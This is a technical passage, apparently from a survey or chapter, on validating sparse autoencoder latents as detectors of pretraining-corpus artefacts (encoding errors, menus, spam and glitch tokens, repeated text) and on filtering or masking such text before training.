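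These scores can disagree. One feature responded strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, so its purity was low. Puri and colleagues also tested the 10% of neurons in a Llama model that scored best on an older test of automatic labels. These neurons had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and their purity was worse. A good label score is therefore weak evidence of precision. Even high purity does not guarantee high precision in a corpus, because the researchers deliberately included the most strongly activating passages, where the labelled property is likely to be much more common.

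### Deliberately damaged text

For many artefacts, a researcher can make better test text by reproducing the fault. They could save clean pages as UTF-8 and read them back as Windows-1252, merge two columns line by line, or leave a page's menu in place during extraction. Each damaged page then has a clean version on the same subject, so a difference in the latent's activity must come from the damage. The researcher can measure sensitivity on the damaged pages and a false alarm rate on the clean ones. But real damage may be patchier, so sensitivity on real pages could be lower.

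The test also needs legitimate text that resembles the artefact, such as intact French and Chinese for the Pythia-70M latent.

A latent can also respond to damaged text simply because the text is unusual. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple GPT-4-written stories that presumably contained no typos. They then added one typo each to a growing share of the words, keeping each word's length the same. When every word had a typo, the text activated nearly 30% more distinct latents on average than the clean stories. The number of active latents also rose when they added typos to exam questions for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on ordinary web text.

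Some latents that activate on mojibake may be unrelated to encoding. A researcher can check by testing them on random typos, shuffled words and rare languages. A latent that responds equally to all of these marks unusual text, and a filter based on it would probably delete dialect and experimental poetry along with the errors.

### Whether the model uses the latent

If ablating a latent (setting it to zero or to a typical value) changes the predictions, the model was using that part of the activation. For an artefact, the natural measure is prediction error. In the earlier menu example, recognising a menu reduced the error on the vertical bar after "Home" from 3.5 bits to 0.15. If a single latent carried this information, ablating it should raise the error in menus towards 3.5 bits and barely affect prose. If ablation changes nothing, the model might ignore the latent or might get the same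 information from other latents.

Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation, whether or not the latent was active. If steering makes a model write menu items in the middle of an article, the direction can cause that behaviour. But this result does not show that the model relies on the latent when it reads real menus, since adding a large multiple can produce activations that no real text would.

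*FADE* measures faithfulness by steering the latent at several strengths and keeping the strength that produces the labelled property most often. If the property appears in 10% of outputs with the latent at zero and in 55% at the best strength, the score is (0.55 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.5. Choosing the best of several strengths can inflate the score by chance, so a researcher should confirm the effect at that strength on new prompts.

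Researchers often find latents by correlation and then assume those latents have the largest effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this assumption with four model–SAE pairs on simple tasks such as recalling capital cities. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that ranked first on observed activations barely changed this probability, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo et al. picked this example after seeing their results, so it is only an illustration.

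The overall results also favour the gradient over a linear probe. For each ablation, the researchers used both to predict whether the correct answer would become more or less likely. The probe's predictions were right in 17–35% of cases, depending on the model. Those from the gradient, which estimates how the output responds to a small change in the activation, were right in 91–97%. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage because it read only the last token, so it often predicted no change for latents that were active earlier in the prompt. The researchers counted these predictions as errors.

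A latent can correlate with a model's output without affecting it. Suppose an activation contains two numbers that are always equal on natural text, and the model uses only the second. A latent that reads the first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing that number has no effect. Examining more natural text would never reveal this, because the two numbers never differ there. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also show that using the gradient to choose which latents to ablate takes little compute, but is reliable only for moderate changes. When they steered at five times a latent's highest observed activation, the actual effect usually differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half.

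A latent can also have the right direction but no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that up to 77% of the features a poor SAE had apparently recovered had no causal effect, compared with 9% for an excellent one. Some of the inert latents matched the direction of a known feature almost exactly. These percentages come mainly from small artificial models, so they may not hold for SAEs for large models.

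Even a clear effect needs a comparison, because almost any change to an activation alters the output a little. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics study, compares each candidate with latents that are active about as often. It excludes latents that are active so often that removing them damages the reconstruction overall. The same comparison would suit artefacts. If ablating a menu latent harms predictions in menus no more than ablating other latents that are active about as often, the result is not evidence that the latent is specific to menus.

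### The text used to inspect a latent

A latent's apparent meaning can come from the text a researcher happens to read. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before SAEs came into use for language models. They ran sentences from four datasets through BERT and read the ten sentences from each dataset that most activated a given neuron.

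Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each dataset. In questions from the website Quora, it responded to people asking what a song meant. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, it responded to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that began with a date. In novels, the sentences that activated it most described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. The neurons that the researchers examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

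Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another.

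SAE latents are sparser than BERT's neurons, so the problem may be less severe for them, but the advice to use several datasets still applies. A latent that seems to mark encoding errors in the Pile might respond to mathematical symbols in a corpus of scientific papers.

### Random models as a control

The text used to train an SAE can also shape its latents. One way to estimate this effect is to train an SAE on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) passed web text through trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and through versions with random weights, then trained SAEs on the activations (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*).

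In many settings, automatic labels scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at the largest size. The scores fell to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. A random network evidently preserves enough of the difference between tokens for an SAE to recover it. But latents from random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from trained models responded to more varied tokens in later layers.

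An artefact with its own token, such as a common junk string, could therefore have a well-labelled latent even in a random model. The latent would still find the string in any text, but it would not be evidence that a trained model had learned anything about the string. A latent that recognises menus by their layout, whatever words they contain, would be better evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still capture much more from trained models than from random ones, but they object to treating average label scores as proof that they do.

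In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their baselines scored 0.87 for label quality and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. But the baseline that did best at editing was the least random, since training could still turn each latent's direction by up to 37 degrees. With completely fixed directions, the editing score was only 0.57–0.62. Training therefore matters, though less than the standard scores suggest.

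A second experiment is more worrying for detecting rare artefacts. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE with good reconstruction scores can therefore lack latents for most rare features.

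### Other seeds, amounts of data and training text

If a latent reflects something stable in the model, it should reappear when researchers retrain the SAE, but often it does not. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. With text from the Pile, 54% of latents had a close match in the other SAE for GPT-2 Small, but only 11% did for Llama 3.1 8B.

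Too little training data may explain part of this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared smaller training runs with one that used 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data still reconstructed activations almost as well, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether latents will reappear.

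A latent that does not reappear in a second SAE may still be meaningful. Earlier research that Ghosh and colleagues summarise found that unstable latents tend to lie in the same small regions of activation space from one SAE to the next. Two SAEs can divide such a region differently. For an artefact, it therefore makes more sense to check whether a latent or small group of latents in the second SAE is active on the same damaged tokens than to compare the latents' directions.

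Cho and colleagues also varied the training text, expecting SAEs to be less stable when the text was unfamiliar to the model. They compared post-training instruction data with text the model had generated itself. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents matched across seeds when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, but only 13% when they were trained on the instruction dataset FLAN. SAEs trained on ordinary web text were usually slightly more stable than those trained on the model's own text. Web text is therefore a reasonable choice for an SAE meant to find pretraining artefacts.

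They also counted "fake features", which they define as latents active on more than 10% of random token sequences. This would be a misleading test for artefacts, because a latent that correctly detected gibberish would count as fake.

The risk is greatest when researchers train an SAE on the same text they want to explain. Nagilla and colleagues trained one on their post-training data, which consisted of high- and low-scoring solutions to problems. They selected the latents that best separated the two groups, then measured how tightly the groups clustered on those latents. On a scale from −1 to 1, the score was 0.79 with the selected latents and 0.005 with all 16,384. Most of the apparent structure came from choosing latents and evaluating them on the same solutions.

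Their conclusion that the latents mostly tracked whether a solution was complete rests partly on a classifier that used only the solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed, and whether it had a boxed answer. This classifier's average AUC was 0.70, but it varied widely between test splits. A classifier that used the words still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and answer formatting, so completeness probably accounts for a large part of the difference but not all of it. They did not train an SAE on unfiltered solutions, which would have shown whether selecting by reward mattered.

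None of these controls proves that an artefact was in the pretraining corpus. The best evidence is finding it there, which is possible for Pythia because its corpus, the Pile, is public. When the corpus is secret, researchers can only test whether the model reproduces the artefact, as Snoswell and colleagues did with "vegetative electron microscopy". Researchers who train their own model can also plant an artefact beforehand to be certain of its origin, as some have done with preference data.

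### Choosing an SAE by its benchmark scores

A researcher choosing among several SAEs might pick the one with the best published scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the main benchmark suite, SAEBench, by repeating each test on the same SAE with different seeds, tracking the scores during training, and comparing them with the ground truth on the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*.

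Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), one of the two tests that failed, is the test closest to removing artefacts. It starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the latents most associated with the irrelevant property. When the test ablated 500 latents, scores fell as the SAEs trained, so an untrained SAE looked better than a trained one. Even with the usual ten latents, scores still fell for two of the four SAEs. On artificial activations, worse SAEs scored better when the test ablated many latents.

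The other test that failed was Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which checks whether ablating the latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected. With 50 latents, its average score was 0.094, but two single runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. Ghosh and colleagues had found that TPP scores hardly changed with the amount of training data, which could be a weakness of the test.

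The most reliable test was sparse probing on the 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues, although it distinguished poorly between SAEs of similar design. Chanin could not check label scores against the truth because artificial features have no meaning in words. These benchmarks average over many latents and mostly common concepts, so a direct test on a few hundred damaged pages would better show whether an SAE can detect a particular artefact.

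### A test protocol

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* tests whether a latent is associated with a property, then whether it is selective, and finally whether it has a causal effect. The following protocol adapts that order to artefacts and adds checks on where the artefact came from.

1. Define the artefact by the fault that produces it, and list legitimate text that looks similar. For encoding errors, the list would include intact French and Chinese, as well as articles that discuss mojibake.

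2. Set aside test documents before looking at any latents. Choose the latents and their thresholds using only the remaining documents, and consider groups of latents, because the SAE may have divided the artefact among several.

3. Reproduce the fault in clean test pages, in several languages and at several levels of severity. Measure sensitivity on the damaged pages and false alarms on their clean twins.

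4. Run the detector on the legitimate text from step 1 and on text with unrelated damage, such as random typos. Compare it with a linear probe and a simple text rule. If searching for "Ã©" works equally well, use the search.

5. Run the detector on a random sample of the corpus. Mix at least 200 flagged documents with unflagged ones, and have someone judge them without knowing which are which. Calculate the precision, then repeat the exercise on a second corpus.

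6. To claim that the model uses the latent, ablate it on damaged and clean text and measure the change in prediction error. Do the same with other latents of similar density and with random changes of equal size. Steering can add evidence that the latent affects what the model writes.

7. To claim that the model learned the feature in pretraining, look for latents with the same behaviour in an SAE with another seed and in one trained on different text. Then train an SAE on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If an equally good latent appears there, the original latent is not evidence of learning.

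8. Search the pretraining corpus for the artefact and trace several examples back to their source pages. If the corpus is not public, test whether the model reproduces the artefact, and describe its origin as inferred.

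## What features show about a corpus

Many developers keep their pretraining corpora secret, so outsiders have to infer what the text contained from the model. SAE latents are one possible source of evidence. Researchers have also studied the vectors a model learns for individual tokens, the attention heads that copy text, and the order in which features appear during training.

### Artefact features reported so far

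Reports of artefact features range from a bare automatic label to a careful study of a single latent.

| Pattern | Model | Evidence | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecodable characters | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Two conflicting automatic labels | None reported |
| Web markup | Pythia-70M | Automatic label and three promoted tokens | None reported |
| Base64 | One-layer model trained on the Pile | Examples at all activation strengths | Detailed checks of one latent |
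| Missing formulas | Gemma 2 2B | Reading of the top documents | Steering, which suggested a different meaning |
| Odd punctuation | Gemma 2 2B | Higher or lower values in affected texts | Repeated in three subject areas |

Neuronpedia labels the Llama latent both as "Non-English text" and as a response to the replacement character � and other garbled tokens. If the first label is right, a filter built on this latent would delete foreign-language pages. The dashboard has no example text that could show which label is right, only a density of 0.005%. The promoted tokens don't help either, since they include "honeymoon" and "coordinate" and have weights no higher than 0.07. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is also post-trained, so it could have learned the feature after pretraining.

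The web markup latent, number 9856 in layer 4 of Pythia-70M, has a density of 0.094% on text from the Pile. Neuronpedia lists "xhtml", "DTD" and "dtd" among the ten tokens the latent promotes most, and all three occur in the standard declaration at the top of an XHTML page. The other seven are continuation bytes with no obvious connection to markup. Even if the latent does respond to such declarations, they are not always artefacts, because the Pile contains code and programming questions in which they are part of the content.

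Base64 latents have better support. Bricken and colleagues examined one in about as much detail as the Arabic-script latent. In the one-layer model they studied, a dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three, including one that responded to base64 encoding ASCII text. But base64 is only sometimes an artefact, so even a latent that detected it perfectly would also flag base64 that isn't an artefact.

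The remaining two entries come from labelled data for detecting machine-written text. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) used texts by people and by models ranging from T5 to GPT-4o. The researchers summed each latent's values over all the tokens in a text and trained a classifier on the sums. They then read the texts with the highest sums for the most useful latents. Some of these latents were "noise" features, which respond to unnatural leftovers in the text.

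Latent 1416 was highly active on scientific documents that had lost their formulas in parsing. One Wikipedia passage about a theorem had blanks where the names of two sets should have been. But when the researchers steered Gemma with this latent, GPT-4o described the result as more abstract and philosophical writing. The researchers reconcile the two findings by treating missing formulas as an extreme case of unclear writing. A simpler explanation is that steering with a latent need not produce the kind of text that activates it.

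Latent 4560 responded to informal web discussions, including the timestamps left over from forum pages. One of the examples is labelled as the output of a BLOOM model, although it contains forum footers with usernames, dates and times. BLOOM had probably learned this page template in pretraining and reproduced it as if it were part of the conversation.

Kuznetsov and colleagues tested for odd punctuation more systematically. Human texts in the collection often had spaces before commas or commas at the start of a line, probably because of preprocessing. For each anomaly, the researchers took the three subject areas where it was most common. Within each area, they ranked the latents by the difference in average value between human texts with and without the anomaly, then kept those in the top ten in all three areas. In layer 16, three latents qualified for ellipses of more than three dots and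 two for commas after line breaks, but none for spaces before commas. Latent 8689, which responded to long ellipses, was also one of the best detectors of text by GPT models, so part of its success may depend on formatting. The ranking does not measure how precise or sensitive any of these latents is.

### From a latent to the corpus

If a latent responds to an artefact and the model learned the feature in pretraining, the artefact was frequent or useful enough to learn. We cannot infer from this how common it was, because the benefit of representing a pattern depends on both how often it occurs and how much it improves each prediction. For example, a rare but very regular page menu may have its own feature even when a more common kind of noise does not.

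A latent's density is also an unreliable measure of how much of a corpus is garbled. The Pythia-70M latent for encoding errors described earlier has a density of 0.006%. Neuronpedia lists another latent from the same SAE with nearly the same label, "non-standard characters or encoding errors in the text", and a density of 1.746%. As estimates of the share of garbled text, these densities differ by a factor of nearly 300. The second latent promotes "fonts" and "amsbsy", the name of a LaTeX package, so it may respond to typesetting code.

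The estimate therefore needs the correction introduced earlier, which multiplies density by precision and divides by sensitivity. If, for illustration, the latent with a density of 0.006% had a precision of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.5, encoding errors would make up 0.006% × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0096% of the tokens. With a precision of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.9, the estimate would be 0.0007%. Swapping those two values would raise it to 0.054%, about 80 times as much. A published density is therefore of little use until someone has measured the latent's precision and sensitivity.

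The estimate applies only to the text on which the density was measured. Pythia-70M was trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, so a notice that appears on thousands of pages could be much more common in the dashboard's text than in the training corpus.

Converting a share of tokens into a share of pages requires knowing how long the pages are and how the bad tokens are spread across them. A share of 0.0096% is 96 tokens per million. If pages average 1,000 tokens, this could mean ten bad tokens on about one page in 100, or one entirely garbled page in about 10,000.

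### A model trained only on Jane Austen

What features show about a corpus is easier to check when people know the corpus well. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a 12-layer model from scratch on seven works by Jane Austen (935,517 tokens). They then used the same text to train SAEs with 3,072 latents on the model's activations at layers 6 and 12.

Each latent was interpreted by looking at the ten sentences that most activated it, from a set of 318 compiled on 11 themes such as marriage, wealth and duty. A latent was assigned a theme if at least four of its ten sentences shared it. The clearest latents concerned gender. For latent 2952 in layer 12, all ten sentences were about men. Several latents combined marriage with wealth, as the novels do.

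Mahran and Simbeck describe class, society, family and reputation as prominent in the corpus, but these themes were missing from the highest-ranked latents. Someone who saw only those latents would have underestimated them. Mahran and Simbeck suggest that the model may spread the themes over many latents. They also argue that the weak representation of class matches Austen's treatment of it as an implicit background. That argument is hard to test, because either a strong or a weak latent for class could then be taken to reflect the novels.

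The matches should also be compared with chance. If each latent's top ten sentences were drawn at random from 11 themes of equal size, about 9% of latents would still receive a theme. Chance is unlikely to produce ten matches out of ten, but four of the six best latents in layer 6 had only five matches. Ablating theme-related latents lowered accuracy by 10.7% in layer 12 but only 0.87% in layer 6, and Chanin later found this type of test unreliable.

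None of this concerns artefacts, because Mahran and Simbeck had removed the chapter headings, the transcribers' notes and the underscores that marked italics. Leaving them in would be a useful experiment, since researchers could count each pattern exactly and find out how often it has to occur before the model has a feature for it.

### Tokens left over from discarded text

A model's vocabulary can contain strings that were rare or absent in its pretraining corpus. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Developers often train the tokeniser on different text from the model. If a junk string is common in the tokeniser's text but developers remove it before pretraining, its token remains in the vocabulary and the model never learns how to use it.

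The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that this and similar tokens made models behave strangely. They noticed them because the tokens' embeddings, the vectors a model first uses to represent tokens, were unusually close to the average of all embeddings.

Land and Bartolo (2024) automated the search for tokens that a model has hardly seen in training in *Fishing for Magikarp*. In many models, an input embedding changes substantially only when its token appears in the training text. Otherwise it stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so a very short embedding suggests that the model has hardly seen the token. For models that use the same vectors for input and output, Land and Bartolo instead measured how closely each vector's direction matched that of tokens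 known to be unused. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens, and counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%.

OLMo v1.7's pretraining data is public, so the method could be checked against real token counts. The embedding scores correlated strongly with those counts over ten orders of magnitude. Testing only the most suspicious 2% of tokens confirmed 175, compared with 191 from testing nearly the whole vocabulary. This is much stronger evidence about a pretraining corpus than any of the latents in the survey provides.

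The results also show that leftover tokens reflect a mismatch between the text used to build a model's vocabulary and the text used to train the model. Pythia 6.7B and OLMo use almost the same vocabulary, which came from the Pile. Pythia was also trained on the Pile and had only 14 confirmed leftover tokens, while OLMo was trained on a different corpus and had 178. The search also confirmed "SolidGoldMagikarp" as a leftover token in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's vocabulary, but not in GPT-2 itself. Researchers are still working on repairs, such as the changes to tokenisation in *GlitchPatch* (2026).

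Many of GPT-4o's longer Chinese tokens are spam. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the roughly 1,600 tokens in its vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters. A panel of experts classified 46.6% as polluted, mostly with phrases from gambling sites (27.7%) and pornography sites (13.2%). GPT-4o could repeat 96% of the normal tokens but only 54% of the polluted ones.

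Some of these phrases come from pages about gambling or pornography, but others were added to unrelated pages. In mC4, a multilingual web corpus, one otherwise mostly normal Chinese news page contained a gambling phrase 67 times, at the top and bottom.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how common such text was. Byte-pair encoding numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so frequent strings tend to have low numbers. The researchers fitted this relationship on four public corpora:

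frequency ≈ *a* × (token number)^*b*,

where *b* is negative. For mC4, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, compared with a measured 2.14%. The method therefore gave the right order of magnitude but overestimated the total by almost half.

They then applied the method to GPT-4o, whose vocabulary has a token for the Chinese name of Yui Hatano, a Japanese adult film actress. They estimated that web pages related to her name made up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese pretraining data. When they mixed such pages into the Pile in that proportion and built a new tokeniser, the name's token ID was 181,497, close to its ID of 185,946 in GPT-4o. The estimate is consistent with GPT-4o's vocabulary, but OpenAI has not published data that could confirm it.

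They also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello". They seem to have misread their own formula. The two token numbers differ by less than 1.5%, which implies similar frequencies. But the formula multiplies frequency by length in bytes, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, so length alone would account for a factor of 2.5.

Token numbers reflect the text used to build the tokeniser, which OpenAI may have filtered before pretraining. Such filtering could explain why GPT-4o has trouble repeating the polluted tokens. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that the phrases these tokens represent were common in pretraining but missing from later training.

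OpenAI's open-weight *gpt-oss* models provide some further evidence because their embeddings are public. According to OpenAI's documentation, they use an extended version of GPT-4o's vocabulary. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 post, reports that many Chinese spam tokens have unusually long embeddings, whereas tokens unused in training should have short ones. A reader objected that many factors affect embedding length and that the claim needed ablations.

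In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the post's author asked GPT-5 to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. GPT-5 was right every time for 18 of them and wrong every time for 19. A model receives a token as a number, with no information about its spelling, so it can translate the token only if the token appeared in its training data. GPT-5's training data therefore included some of the spam phrases. It need not have included the websites they came from, because GitHub hosts both spam and lists of phrases for moderators to block. GPT-5 and related models tended to recognise the phrases with more GitHub search results, although those phrases may be more common everywhere.

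### Repeated text and copying

Repeated text can damage the parts of a model that copy from context. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% repeated a small subset. When the subset was 0.1% of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as well as a model half its size.

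The researchers suggest that the model sacrifices some general ability to memorise the copies. The full-size model has an error of about 2.0 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), and a half-size model has an error of about 2.2. Suppose that memorising the copies uses half the model's capacity but reduces the error on them to zero. The average training error is then

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly below 2.0. A large subset with only a few repeats is too hard to memorise, and a tiny one with very many repeats takes little capacity. The damage therefore peaks between these extremes.

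Repeated training data harmed copying more than it harmed general prediction. The researchers measured copying with a paragraph from *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data and was repeated the most harmful number of times, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size. Their error on ordinary text was no worse than that of models 15% smaller. The repeated data also weakened induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the same continuation. Their matching ability fell, on average, to the level of models 32% smaller.

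In a passage that had already mentioned the Potters several times, a one-layer model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while one trained with 10% repeated data gave it less than 4%.

The repeated subset consisted of ordinary training text, so the experiment does not isolate artefacts. A 100-token licence notice that appears a million times probably takes little capacity to memorise and may do little harm of this kind. Books or newspaper issues that survive deduplication in dozens of copies are a greater concern. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that as few as two repeats could harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but expected longer training to reduce the damage.

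Poor copying is not enough to show that a corpus contains duplicates, because it can have other causes. A developer who suspects particular passages can instead track the model's error on them during training. In these experiments, the damage was greatest around the point where the error on the repeated text approached zero.

### When features appear during training

*How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025) compares six checkpoints, or copies saved during pretraining, of a Japanese-English model with 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint and classified 100 of its latents by hand. At step 100, latents were active on apparently random fragments. By step 10,000, many responded to a single token, such as the Japanese word for "equipment". At the end of training, more responded to an idea in both languages, such as the definition of a term.

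SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint cannot be used to track an individual feature, because latent 9 at one checkpoint has no connection with latent 9 at the next. Using the final checkpoint's SAE throughout does not work either. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried this with the output weights of Pythia-160M and found that the SAE failed on early checkpoints. If such an SAE shows no sign of an artefact early in training, it may have missed it.

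Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders, which share one set of latents across several checkpoints but have separate encoder and decoder weights for each. For Pythia-1B, they trained the crosscoders on 400 million tokens from the Pile. They estimated how much ablating each latent would affect subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint, and divided each effect by the total across checkpoints.

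A latent for the token "man" scored 0.52 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. A latent for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points. In general, latents for particular tokens became less important during training, while latents for grammatical categories became more important.

Neither study tracked an artefact. Inaba and colleagues trained their SAEs on the opening tokens of Wikipedia articles, which contain few menus or scanning errors. Bayazit and colleagues selected latents that mattered for grammar. They found a small group that mattered after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but hardly at all after 4 billion. These latents were often active on random tokens, punctuation or line breaks. This activity could reflect artefacts or ordinary formatting.

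If artefact features appear in the same order as features generally do, those for mojibake and other distinctive strings should appear before those that detect a menu from its layout. Pythia would be a good model for testing this because its checkpoints and corpus are public. Researchers could run a crosscoder on clean and deliberately damaged pages and record when in training each feature first responds to the damage.

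## Removing artefacts from pretraining data

Once a feature has proved to be a reliable detector, developers still have to choose what to do with the text it flags. They can drop the whole document, cut the faulty line, repair it, or keep it as context but exclude its tokens from the training loss. The best choice depends on how much good text surrounds the fault and how often the detector is wrong.

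### One faulty line in a long document

Suppose a scanned history chapter has 8,000 tokens, and 20 of them are a page header that interrupts a sentence.

| Treatment | Good tokens lost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the document | 7,980 | The corpus loses a whole chapter |
| Cut the line | 0 | A wrong cut leaves a gap in the text |
| Repair the line | 0 | A wrong repair adds invented text |
| Exclude the line from the loss | 0 | The sentence stays interrupted |

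Cutting a faulty line works best when the line interrupts a sentence, because the two halves then join up again. If the line is a garbled part of the sentence itself, cutting it would join the lines before and after into a new broken sentence, so repair is better if the damage is reversible. A program can often turn "Ã©" back into "é" by reversing the wrong decoding step. OCR errors are harder to repair, since correcting them reliably takes the page image. A language model could guess the missing words, but it might replace an obvious error with plausible but incorrect text.

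Excluding tokens from the loss is called masking. The training objective becomes

−Σ *m*_t log *p*(token *t* | preceding tokens) ÷ Σ *m*_t,

where *m*_t is 0 for the header's tokens and 1 for all others. The model gets no training in producing the header, but the header remains in the context for later tokens. The model can therefore still learn to continue a sentence after an interruption.

Dropping documents makes sense when most of the text is damaged, but it wastes a lot of good text when the fault is isolated. If one chapter in ten contained such a header, dropping those chapters would discard 10% of the corpus to remove 0.025% of its tokens. Dropping also loses more text to false alarms, since each one removes 8,000 tokens, compared with 20 for masking. When an artefact is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the detector does well on a balanced test. A developer can therefore use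 a less precise detector for masking than for dropping.

Developers already apply several of these treatments to pretraining data without using SAEs. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. Its developers found advertisements, navigation bars and boilerplate in web pages they had already filtered, so they fine-tuned a language model to detect noise line by line.

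According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers of the open model OLMo 2 dropped any document in which a string of 1 to 13 tokens occurred at least 32 times in a row. As a safeguard, their training program also looked for such repetitions as it loaded the data and masked the sequences that contained them.

Masking whole sequences can waste a lot of good text. In the example above, masking a full sequence of 4,096 tokens because of one header would discard about half the chapter. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers inserted known documents into an OLMo 2 model's training data, and the repetition rule masked 43 chunks from 18 of them. For two documents that appeared only once, it masked their only chunk, so the model learned nothing from them.

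More precise masks are common in post-training, where developers usually mask the user's prompt and train only on the response. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) also masks individual tokens in the response that score as noise. To do the same in pretraining, a developer needs a label for every token in a corpus of trillions.

### From latents to token labels

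In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used SAE latents to produce such labels for pretraining data. They wanted to prevent a model from learning medicine while preserving its knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Medicine was a proxy for dangerous knowledge, which their models were too small to acquire. Their work is the most complete example of using SAE latents to filter a corpus before training, though it did not address artefacts.

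Rathi and Radford started with an SAE of about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each latent, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the description was medical. Discarding descriptions that scored below 0.9 on an automatic test left 600 medical latents.

They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these latents were unusually active on it, meaning at least four standard deviations above their average. Requiring two latents gave some protection against bad descriptions and against latents only loosely related to medicine. They then extended each label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical latent was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. This let them label a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", rather than just the last word.

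The labels still contained errors, so Rathi and Radford used them to train a classifier instead of filtering with them directly. They labelled 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. From these they drew 8.2 million tokens for training, half of them medical.

The classifier consists of two small language models and a linear probe. One model reads the text forwards and the other backwards, and the probe uses the activations of both. The words after a token often clarify what it means. For example, "virus" could belong to a medical text or one about computer security. Gemma reads only forwards, so its latents cannot use later words.

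Rathi and Radford measured classifier quality with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and sensitivity *S* as 2*PS* ÷ (*P* + *S*). On web pages held out from training, the final classifier scored 0.894 with 224 million parameters for each reading direction. A probe on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812. Most of the gain came from combining the two directions, which raised the score to 0.880 with only 61 million parameters each.

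These scores measure agreement with the SAE's labels, so if the latents systematically miss some kind of medical text, the classifier can learn to miss it too and still score well.

### The cost of labelling a trillion tokens

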